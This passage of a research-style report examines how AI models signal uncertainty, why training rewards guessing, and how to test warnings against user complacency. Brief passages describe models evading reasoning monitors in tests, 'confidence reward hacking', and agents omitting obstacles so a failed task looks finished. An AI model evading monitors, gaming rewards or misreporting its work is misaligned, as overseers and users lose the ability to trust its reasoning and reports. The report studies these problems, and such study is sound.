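The researchers tried the reverse at ratings of 4 or below. The AI gave a reason in favour of its answer, and people had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. This reduced rejections of its correct answers by 13 to 31 per cent. In another experiment, they used both kinds of explanation in the same session, and the benefits added up.

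A pause with no new information also helped. When their trust was high, people answering science questions made better decisions if they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers did not test the pause on doctors. When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work, did not help.

Finally, the researchers replaced the simulation with a small language model, Llama 3.1. It answered each question ten times, gave the majority answer, and used the share of attempts that agreed as its confidence. If the user's trust was high and at least one attempt had reached the other answer, the system showed the reasoning from such an attempt. People with high trust accepted 42 per cent of the model's wrong answers, compared with 56 per cent in a group that got no such help. This version is closer to what a real assistant could do, because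 the argument against the answer came from the model's own attempts.

The evidence for all these gains is weaker than the number of decisions suggests. Each group had 20 or 30 people, and some contributed far more high-trust decisions than others. When the researchers averaged by person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough relevant decisions to include. The trends were similar, but the samples were too small to show how large the effect is.

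The method also depends on asking people for a trust rating after every answer, which few users would put up with. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways to infer trust from what had happened in the session: the AI's accuracy over its last five answers, how much better it had done than the user, two running averages that gave recent answers more weight, and a model trained on other people's sessions. None worked well. The best scored just under 0.5 on a scale where 1 means finding every high-trust moment with no false alarms. A method would score 0.5 if it found half of those moments and half of its alarms were false.

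### Why signals must be selective

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave students a task with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and most students responded about as often as the alarms were true. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit can carry over to alerts that matter.

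Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong. It flags 50 answers as doubtful, including 6 of the wrong ones. This is quite a good detector, because a flagged answer is 12 times as likely to be wrong as the average answer. Yet 44 of the 50 flags, or 88 per cent, will look needless to the user, and she may now stop checking the 950 unflagged answers, which include the other 4 errors.

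If she used to catch 8 of the 10 errors by checking every answer and now checks only the flagged ones, she will catch at most 6. If she used to catch only 2, the flags could help her a lot. But if she responds to flags about as often as they are right, as Bliss's students did with alarms, she will check only 6 of the 50 flagged answers and probably catch at most one error.

The table below shows what might happen if the assistant needed more doubt to flag an answer, and so flagged fewer, or needed less doubt and flagged more. The row with 50 flags is the same example as before.

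| Answers flagged, out of 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged, out of 10 | Flags that look needless | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 60% | 6 in 990 |
| 50 | 6 | 88% | 4 in 950 |
| 300 | 9 | 97% | 1 in 700 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | none |

The last row is a standing disclaimer, which covers every error but does not tell the user where to look.

Whether she should check the unflagged answers depends on the stakes. With the costs in Lijo's example, checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85 per cent of answers are wrong. Only 0.42 per cent of the unflagged answers are wrong, so she can sensibly skip them. She should spend about 13 minutes on each flagged answer, and 4 or 5 errors will get through in total. Without flags, her best option would be to glance at every answer for less than a minute, which would take more time overall and let 8 or 9 errors through. But if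 a missed error cost ten times as much, she should also spend about 8 minutes on each unflagged answer, and skipping them would be complacent.

Ordinary hedges would do much worse. Suppose an assistant that is wrong 1 per cent of the time hedged as indiscriminately as the models in *Wrong with Confidence*. Out of 1,000 answers, it would hedge on about 110 of the 990 right ones and only 2 or 3 of the 10 wrong ones, so about 98 per cent of its hedges would be needless.

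Flags also become less useful as the assistant improves, unless the detector improves too. If only one answer in 1,000 were wrong and the detector worked as before, nearly 99 per cent of the flags would be on correct answers. A good assistant therefore needs to estimate its own uncertainty very accurately, and its ability to do so depends on how its developers train it.

False alarms may also affect how people treat unflagged answers. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared an aid that missed faults with one that raised false alarms, in a simulated flight task. Misses made people less willing to assume that nothing was wrong when the aid was silent. False alarms had the same effect and also made people respond less well to the alarms. Users of an assistant with unreliable flags might therefore distrust its unflagged answers too. They would then check more, but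 lose much of the time the assistant saves.

A needless flag does less harm if the user can dismiss it quickly. At 13 minutes each, the 44 needless flags in the example take up more than nine hours. If each flag named the doubtful claim and linked to the passage that would settle it, she might need only a minute for each, or 44 minutes in total. "I could not find this judgment in the database" is a better flag than "this answer may contain errors" because the user can check it faster and can see why it appeared.

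### Should an assistant respond to the user's trust?

An assistant that signals only its own doubt can describe an answer the same way to everyone. If it also responds to how much each user trusts it, it might warn a trusting user about an answer and say nothing to a sceptical one. The argument for this is that a warning is useful only if it changes what someone does. A lawyer who opens every citation gains nothing from a reminder to check and would soon tire of it, but a colleague who has stopped opening them might benefit.

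Responding to trust could also help with errors that the assistant does not suspect. In the flagging example, signals based on the assistant's own doubt miss 4 wrong answers. A pause for a very trusting user could expose them. But if the assistant paused on all 950 unflagged answers, there would be about 237 pauses for each error, and the user would probably spend them thinking about something else.

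In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI was wrong about a third of the time, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was usually too high. The same rating would be reasonable for an assistant that is right 99 per cent of the time, and most arguments against that assistant's answers would be arguments against correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when an AI is much more accurate than its user. No one has tested an assistant that can judge whether a user trusts it too much, given its record and the stakes.

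*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people may check a chatbot's answers routinely, whether or not they trust it, which would fit the fixed checking habits that Yazan and colleagues found. If so, trust may also be the wrong thing to measure, because an assistant that used it to decide whom to warn would needlessly warn some trusting people who always check and fail to warn some sceptical people who never do.

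Choosing arguments by their likely effect on the user is the practice most open to the charge of manipulation. In the experiments, the AI gave sceptical people reasons to believe it and trusting people reasons to doubt it, so two people with the same question could see different sides of the evidence. The researchers told GPT-4o to write a convincing case for each diagnosis, whether or not it would have given that diagnosis itself, so a sceptical doctor could be shown a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis. The false message about thinking was plain deception, even though it had no effect. A company could also use only the half of the method that makes sceptics more trusting.

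Srinivasan and Thomason reject manipulative uses and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Disclosure addresses the objection that the modelling is secret, but not that it is patronising. An expert may reasonably resent being made to wait because the assistant classed her as too trusting, especially when its estimate is no more accurate than those in the experiment. On the other hand, people accept reminders triggered by their behaviour in other settings, such as the beep when a driver drifts out of the lane. Drivers can tell what set off the beep and can usually turn the warning off.

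The evidence favours an assistant that decides what to say about an answer based on how much it doubts the answer and what is at stake, and gives every user the same reasons. Users could still choose how often it interrupts them. If a user asked for reminders, the assistant could base them on something she can verify, such as her having accepted 40 citations without opening one. It would not need to guess how much she trusts it, and she could reply that she had checked the citations in another window.

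## Training an assistant to signal uncertainty

To signal doubt well, an assistant must estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and convey that estimate to the user. Many models can make the estimate fairly well. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers could. Much of this information never reaches the user, partly because of how developers train and grade models.

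### Why guessing pays

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it further to give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some false statements almost inevitable, and that later training and testing reward the model for stating them confidently.

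Pretraining causes errors because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on such errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The disagreement was a sign of doubt, but someone who asked once would have seen only one definite date.

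Most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses instead of admitting it doesn't know.

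Human raters may add to the problem. Many developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure. But this training has mixed effects. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that, in models trained on human preferences, confidence stated in words was more accurate than the models' internal probabilities.

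### Penalties that set a threshold

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

points from answering. If the tester sets *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*), this is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold for answering, as the table shows for an answer that is 95 per cent likely to be right.

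| Confidence threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 99 | −4 |
| 99.9% | 999 | −49 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and stating in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. Without a stated threshold, the size of the penalty determines whether a model that answers less often or one that answers more often scores better. With one, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough, which they call behavioural calibration.

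The idea could also help users directly. A lawyer might set the threshold at 99 per cent for filing deadlines and 50 per cent for ideas about how to argue a case. But she would learn only that an answer had passed the threshold, not by how much. High thresholds are also hard to test. At 99.9 per cent, one error cancels the points from 999 right answers, so the score on a test of a few hundred questions would depend mostly on whether the model made even one error.

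### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. To train this, developers need a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence is accurate. The most obvious penalty, the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), would train the model to exaggerate its confidence. If an answer is 70 per cent likely to be right, stating 70 per cent leads to an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 100 per cent leads to only 0.30.

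Squaring the gap solves this. If *p* is the true chance of being right and *q* is the stated confidence, the average penalty is

*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The squared version is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

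If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows in experiments that it can happen on practical datasets.

Damani and colleagues close the loophole by also rewarding correctness. With *a* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

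*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

The table applies it to an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability accurately.

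The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it cannot replace the Brier score here. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and it has no upper limit. For an answer that is 50 per cent likely to be right, accurate confidence leads to an average penalty of 0.69, so the average reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0 per cent confidence gets a reward of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, a model therefore gets a higher average reward by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer is less than about 65 per cent likely to be right.

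### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The model made many attempts at each question, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In each attempt, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence number.

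The main training set had 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six new sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

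| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

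The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task. The ordinary reward made calibration worse on new tasks. It reduced calibration error on the trained task, but probably only because the model, still overconfident, was right more often.

A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62 per cent of the time and states 62 per cent confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model trained with the calibration reward stated higher confidence for the right one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent, the same as chance, for the model trained only to be right. The internal word probabilities of the model trained only to be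 right were far too high overall, but they favoured the right answer 72 per cent of the time, so they contained information that its stated confidence left out.

Training with the calibration reward improved calibration much more than asking for reflection did. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. Skipping it also cut the length of the model's output by more than half.

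In a separate experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems, calibration error similarly fell from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy nearly unchanged. Showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis beforehand improved calibration further but left the model less capable, with its accuracy on non-mathematical tasks falling to 43.8 per cent, below the 47.8 per cent it had before any of this training.

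Researchers have since extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty, and also uses the confidence the model states while still reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the calibration reward to train models to reason about a range of possible answers. A second plausible answer can be more useful to a user than a percentage because it shows what to check.

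### Scoring what a reader would conclude

Few users want a percentage after every sentence, but hedges in ordinary words are harder to score. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) had earlier proposed judging a whole passage by how well it helps a reader forecast the answer to a related question. The reader uses the model's passage to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model gets a higher reward when those probabilities are more accurate. A passage that is confidently wrong or hedges everything leads the reader to a bad forecast.

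Real readers would be too slow for this kind of training, so the researchers trained a neural network to stand in for them. It extracts the candidate answers from the passage, assigns each a probability, and gives every other answer zero. The model being trained to write the passages is also penalized for drifting too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise learn phrases that suit only this artificial reader. The researchers then tested the passages on people and on language models that simulated readers.

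This comes closer than a confidence score to capturing what the user believes after reading, which is what matters for reliance. But the artificial reader takes every hedge into account, while a person who has seen five hundred correct answers that week may skim past them. A developer could in principle train against a reader that skips hedges after a run of correct answers, but the model might then learn to exaggerate its doubts so that this reader notices them, and its words would no longer match its probabilities.

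### When 99 answers in 100 are right

Damani's models were right 62 to 73 per cent of the time on the tasks they trained for, so they had plenty of errors to learn from. A user who has stopped checking after a long run of correct answers is more likely to have an assistant that is right 99 per cent of the time, and the difference between 99 and 99.9 per cent can matter a great deal to her. Suppose Lijo's figures apply, except that a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes. If the assistant states 99.9 per cent confidence in a draft that is 99 per cent likely to be right, she will check for less than a minute when she should check for about 12, and lose about 33 minutes per draft on average.

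The Brier score barely registers that mistake. Its extra penalty is (0.999 − 0.99)², or about 0.00008. The extra logarithmic penalty is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001),

or about 0.014, more than 170 times as much. The table adds a comparison based on the earlier example of an assistant that flags 50 answers in 1,000, including 6 of the 10 wrong ones. It assumes that the assistant states the true chance of being right for each group, 88 per cent for flagged answers and 99.6 per cent for the rest.

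| Extra penalty per answer | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| For stating 99.9% when the truth is 99% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| For stating 99% every time instead of using the flags | 0.0006 | 0.012 |

Correcting a stated confidence of 99.9 per cent to 99 per cent raises Damani's reward by as much as getting one more answer right in about 25,000. Even learning to use the flags raises it by only as much as one more right answer in about 3,000. If training can improve accuracy at all, doing so will raise the reward more.

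The Brier score is so insensitive here because it is equivalent to offering the model a bet at every confidence threshold from 0 to 100 per cent, with equal weight on each. Overstating 99 per cent as 99.9 leads to a wrong choice only on bets between those two numbers, which are 0.9 per cent of the total. The logarithmic penalty puts much more weight on bets near 0 and 100 per cent.

Multiplying the Brier penalty by 170 would bring back the loophole. An answer that was 99 per cent likely to be right would then earn about −0.7 on average, while a deliberate mistake at 0 per cent confidence would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that a scoring rule is safe if its penalty is bounded and correct answers earn enough to outweigh that penalty. For example, a developer could use the logarithmic penalty, limit stated confidence to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, and give 7 points for each right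 answer. Correcting a stated confidence of 99.9 per cent to 99 per cent would then raise the average reward about as much as getting one more answer in 900 right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives general conditions for safe rewards and proves that a construction based on Kalai's thresholds meets them.

Another option is to ask the model how likely it is that every answer in a batch is correct. If each answer is 99 per cent likely to be right and errors are independent, a batch of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. A model that confuses these two accuracy rates receives an extra Brier penalty of about 0.29 per batch on average, which is large enough to learn from.

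All of these changes still need errors to work. If two models are each right 99 per cent of the time, but one states 99 per cent confidence and the other states 99.9, the overconfident model scores better on every correct answer. The calibrated model can catch up only when there is an error. With the Brier score, it takes about 2,000 graded answers before the calibrated model's expected lead is twice its standard error, and with the logarithmic penalty about 1,100. Some training algorithms also rescale the rewards for each question, which enlarges small differences. When every attempt at a question is right, this rescaling favours the attempt that stated the most confidence.

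The usual measure of calibration can also hide the problem. An assistant that is right 99 per cent of the time and always states 100 per cent confidence has a calibration error of 0.01. That is better than the best result in Damani's experiments, but users can't tell from its stated confidence which answers to check. Developers of a very reliable assistant need to measure separately how often its most confident answers are wrong.

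### Errors without doubt

Even a perfectly calibrated assistant will make some errors that its stated confidence doesn't flag. If it gives 1,000 answers at 99.9 per cent confidence, about one will be wrong, and the user can't tell which because all 1,000 have the same stated confidence. Lowering that confidence for every answer would make the signal less accurate and still wouldn't identify the wrong one.

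An assistant can be confidently wrong because its source was wrong or out of date, or because it misread a contract's first clause and reasoned correctly from there. Training can also cause confident errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models grade the answers in several benchmarks and sometimes mark a bluff as correct. If a grader makes the same mistake during training, a calibration reward will teach the assistant to be confident in the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

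Contradictions expose some of these errors. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives should add up to no more than 100 per cent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that on new tasks the total was often higher, even after calibration training. It was still closer to 100 per cent than with ordinary training. An assistant could compare several attempts in this way before it answers, but the method fails if the assistant makes the same mistake every time.

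Detecting errors of that kind requires evidence from outside the model, such as a legal database or a test that runs the code. An assistant can help by stating what it did, without estimating any probability. A statement such as "I found this case in the database but did not read the appeal" is useful even if the assistant has no doubt about the case.

### New tasks and long jobs

The calibration error on the new tasks was still 0.21 after Damani's training. This means that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points, far too much to tell 99 from 99.9 per cent. The model trained on mathematics did slightly worse on non-mathematical tasks, at 0.25. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are high. They used a small model from 2024, and larger models may stay better calibrated on new tasks, but a developer would have to test that on users' own tasks.

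The researchers suggest two reasons why calibration carried over to new tasks. Writing about uncertainty may help, since the error on new tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when they removed the written analysis. The model also had to keep revising its confidence as its accuracy improved during training, which may have taught it more than a fixed set of examples could. The separate model that estimated confidence, which learned from a finished model's answers, did a little worse on new tasks.

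All of these tests used single questions. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, so small errors in confidence add up. If all 100 steps of a job must succeed and failures are independent, 99 per cent confidence in each step means a 37 per cent chance of overall success, and 99.9 per cent means a 90 per cent chance. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, so their chances may be better.

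Long jobs are also harder to grade. A program can check a trivia answer at once, but code that passes its tests may still have a security flaw. Training would have to reward the agent for raising doubts while the user can still act on them. An agent that deletes the wrong files in its third step and reports low confidence at the end may be well calibrated, but its warning comes too late. *RL-ARC* scores confidence before the final answer, but it does so within a chain of reasoning about one question, which is much shorter than a day's work on a company's code.

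### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives a rule of thumb that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". More doubt or higher stakes call for a clearer warning. The words "or should" matter for complacency because they cover a user who would ignore the warning but ought to act on it.

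The document also ranks five outcomes from best to worst. A ranking alone does not determine when to hedge, so the table assigns invented point values to the outcomes.

| Outcome, from best to worst | Example points |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 |

With these points, the assistant should decline to answer if its chance of being right is below 56 per cent, hedge between 56 and 91 per cent, and answer plainly above that. An assistant that is nearly always right would hardly ever hedge. Making it hedge up to 99 per cent would require a penalty of about 21 points for a confident wrong answer. Two developers could therefore follow the same ranking and build assistants that behave very differently in the range that matters after a long run of correct answers.

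By default, OpenAI tells the assistant to use conversational hedges such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer requests them. This sounds more natural, but "I think" doesn't show whether the assistant is 99 or 99.9 per cent sure. OpenAI also recommends placing a hedge near the doubtful part if a significant portion of the answer is uncertain. In one example, the assistant writes a poem with a strict syllable count and suggests that the user double-check the lines.

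Another instruction tells the assistant to omit inessential details it is unsure about. This prevents some errors but also removes a clue that the assistant was unsure. A detail that seems inessential to the assistant may matter to the user, who is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi lists "calibrated" among the qualities that the constitution includes under honesty.

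The test of reflection works quite well for complacency. A user who skips a check because errors are rare and the stakes are small would probably endorse that choice if she knew the figures, but a user who has noticed only a fifth of the errors might not. To apply the test, the assistant has to tell the user what she would need to know, including how often it is wrong on this kind of task. The test also considers only the user's view, even though an error may harm a client or patient.

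These documents state how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. In a preface to the constitution, Anthropic calls the document crucial to Claude's training but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect it.

### What recent tests measure

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which covers honesty and factuality among many other subjects. The Model Spec's examples suggest how uncertainty could be tested. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint, of an uncommon word. The model should recommend a tool for computing it, and an invented hash counts as a violation. Such a question can show whether a model bluffs, but not whether it recognises the one doubtful answer among a hundred good ones.

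In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI reports that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It also reports that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that told them to try. This matters because several methods for training models to signal uncertainty use the doubts that a model writes down as it reasons. If a model can control what it writes there, the absence of written doubt is weaker evidence that it had none. These tests do not show that models hide their doubts in ordinary use.

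*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from counts of bad behaviour in mundane simulated tasks. The objection is weaker against narrow claims, such as claims about how often a model reports a particular kind of problem.

Obstacles that an agent leaves out of its report are worth counting, because users can easily mistake the result for a success. Suppose an agent can't find last year's accounts, estimates the figures from the year before, and reports that the budget is finished. The user adds the job to the assistant's good record. The agent could prevent this without estimating a probability, by reporting the failed attempt to open the file, which is already in its log. But grading may discourage it from doing so. If a grader looks only at the finished budget, admitting that the accounts were missing doesn't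 raise the score, and may lower it if the grader treats the admission as a sign of incomplete work.

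## Testing whether signals work after a long run of correct answers

Counting the obstacles an agent leaves out of its reports shows how complete the reports are, but not whether users would have acted on them. An uncertainty signal is useful only if it helps people catch errors they would otherwise have missed. To show that a signal reduces complacency, an experiment has to test it on people who have already seen a long run of correct answers, and none of the signal experiments described so far did this.

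### What a model's own scores leave out

The usual calibration score sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence. Everything from 90 to 100 per cent falls into one group, although a reliable assistant gives most of its answers in that range. Suppose an assistant states 91 per cent confidence for half of its answers and 99.9 per cent for the rest, but the lower-confidence answers are right 99.9 per cent of the time and the higher-confidence ones only 91 per cent. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 95.45 per cent, so the calibration error is zero, yet a user who follows the signal will check the answers that are more likely to be right and skip those more likely to be wrong. With twenty groups, the calibration error would be 8.9 percentage points. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists this dependence on the number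 of groups among the score's weaknesses.

Real models can often be wrong even when their confidence is very high. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the language model Qwen had over 99 per cent confidence on 68.9 per cent of the English questions, but got only 65.6 per cent of those right. Rescaling a model's confidence with a single number removed most of the calibration error. But after rescaling, another model, Jais, had almost the same confidence on every question, so users could learn very little from it about which answers to check. Most models tested in *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many cultures, were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time when they reported over 90 per cent confidence.

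Developers should therefore report the error rate among answers that carry no warning, since a trusting user won't check those. They also need to report how many answers carry a warning, because an assistant that flags nearly everything will have few unflagged errors. *Wrong with Confidence* similarly reports the share of questions a model attempts and the error rate among its attempts. Removing a key detail from the questions cut the share attempted from 98 to 66 per cent, but still raised the error rate among attempts from 39 to 52 per cent. About 1,000 unflagged answers from each of two assistants are enough to tell an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, and a program can often grade them.

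A model's scores are a poor guide to what people achieve with it. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered test questions with a chatbot's help. GPT-4o on its own beat the smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. The gap shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used the models, partly because users left information out of their questions and partly because they corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes.

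Asking people what they think of an assistant does not reliably show how it affects their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their decisions about donating money were no different from those of people who got no advice.

### An experiment with runs of 5, 50 and 200 answers

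One suitable task is preparing short financial briefs. An assistant supplies each figure with a link to the company's filing, where participants can check it. The researchers verify every figure beforehand, so the only errors are the ones they plant.

Everyone should get the final planted error at the same point, here the 211th answer, so that time on task is equal. Before that, each person gets one block of ten answers, four of them wrong, and learns immediately which four. All the other answers before the final error are correct. The block's position varies between people, which changes how long ago they last saw the assistant fail. The simplest design would instead plant one error after 5, 50 or 200 correct answers, chosen at random for each person, but people who reach the error after 200 answers have also worked much longer, so fatigue could explain a lower catch rate.

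| Length of the final run | Correct answers before the block | Block | Correct answers after the block | Final planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 10 answers, 4 wrong | 5 | Answer 211 |
| 50 | 150 | 10 answers, 4 wrong | 50 | Answer 211 |
| 200 | None | 10 answers, 4 wrong | 200 | Answer 211 |

By the final error, everyone has done the same amount of work and seen the same number of failures. If people with longer final runs catch the final error less often, learned trust is a likely cause. If the catch rate is equally low after all three runs, fatigue is a better explanation. The block at the start of the 200-answer condition helps measure initial trust, because someone who accepts a wrong figure among the first few answers can't have learned that trust from the assistant's record in the experiment.

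Recent errors might also make people more alert without changing their trust. To test this, the researchers could give half the participants a break shortly before the final error. If the length of the run still matters after a break, alertness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adding a group that sees no errors before the final one would show whether the first error is especially hard to catch.

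Within each run length, the researchers randomly assign people to get no signal, a reminder after every answer to check it, or flags on selected answers. The flags should be as fallible as a real assistant's. With the detector from the earlier example, which flags 60 per cent of wrong answers and about 4 per cent of right ones, a participant would see about nine needless flags before the final error. A random 60 per cent of participants would see a flag on the final error. If every planted error had a flag, the experiment could not show whether flags make people careless about unflagged answers.

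The researchers also have to make checking worthwhile. Five of the 211 answers (2.4 per cent) are wrong. For someone who earns $15 an hour, a one-minute check costs 25 cents, so checking every answer pays only if a missed error costs her more than about $10.50. Chang and colleagues paid 10 cents per correct answer, which was reasonable for their purpose. At that rate, a participant in this experiment who checked nothing would be choosing sensibly, and the researchers could not call her complacent.

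### How many people it would take

Each person either catches the final error or misses it. If the true catch rates in two groups are *p* and *q*, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*p* − *q*)²

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Telling apart the early and late catch rates of Anthropic's testers, about 17 and 5 per cent, takes 103 people per group, or 927 for all nine combinations of run length and signal. At a minute per answer, that is more than 3,000 hours of work.

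The number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| What the researchers want to detect | Catch rates compared | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A large decline over a long run | 17% and 5% | 103 |
| A smaller decline | 10% and 5% | 432 |
| A signal that helps a lot after a long run | 5% and 30% | 33 |
| A signal that prevents the decline | 17% to 5% without it, 17% throughout with it | 257 in each of four groups |
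| Less care with unflagged answers | 5% and 3% | About 1,500 |

The experiment could therefore show with fairly few people that a good signal raises the catch rate after 200 correct answers. Showing that the signal prevents the decline takes more people, because the researchers have to compare two declines. A small loss of care with unflagged answers is the hardest effect to detect. Only 40 per cent of people in the flag condition get an unflagged final error, so detecting it would need nearly 3,800 people in that condition alone.

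Planting several errors at the end of each person's run would produce more data, but anyone who noticed one would no longer be seeing an unbroken run of correct answers. People with fixed checking habits would also tend to catch all of the errors or none, so extra errors would add less information than extra people.

### What to count

Besides the catch rate, the researchers need to count needless checks and objections to correct figures. They can log opened links and web searches, as Villavicencio and colleagues did. *Verification Without Distrust* points out that chatbot users can also regenerate an answer or ask the system to explain it, so the log should include these too.

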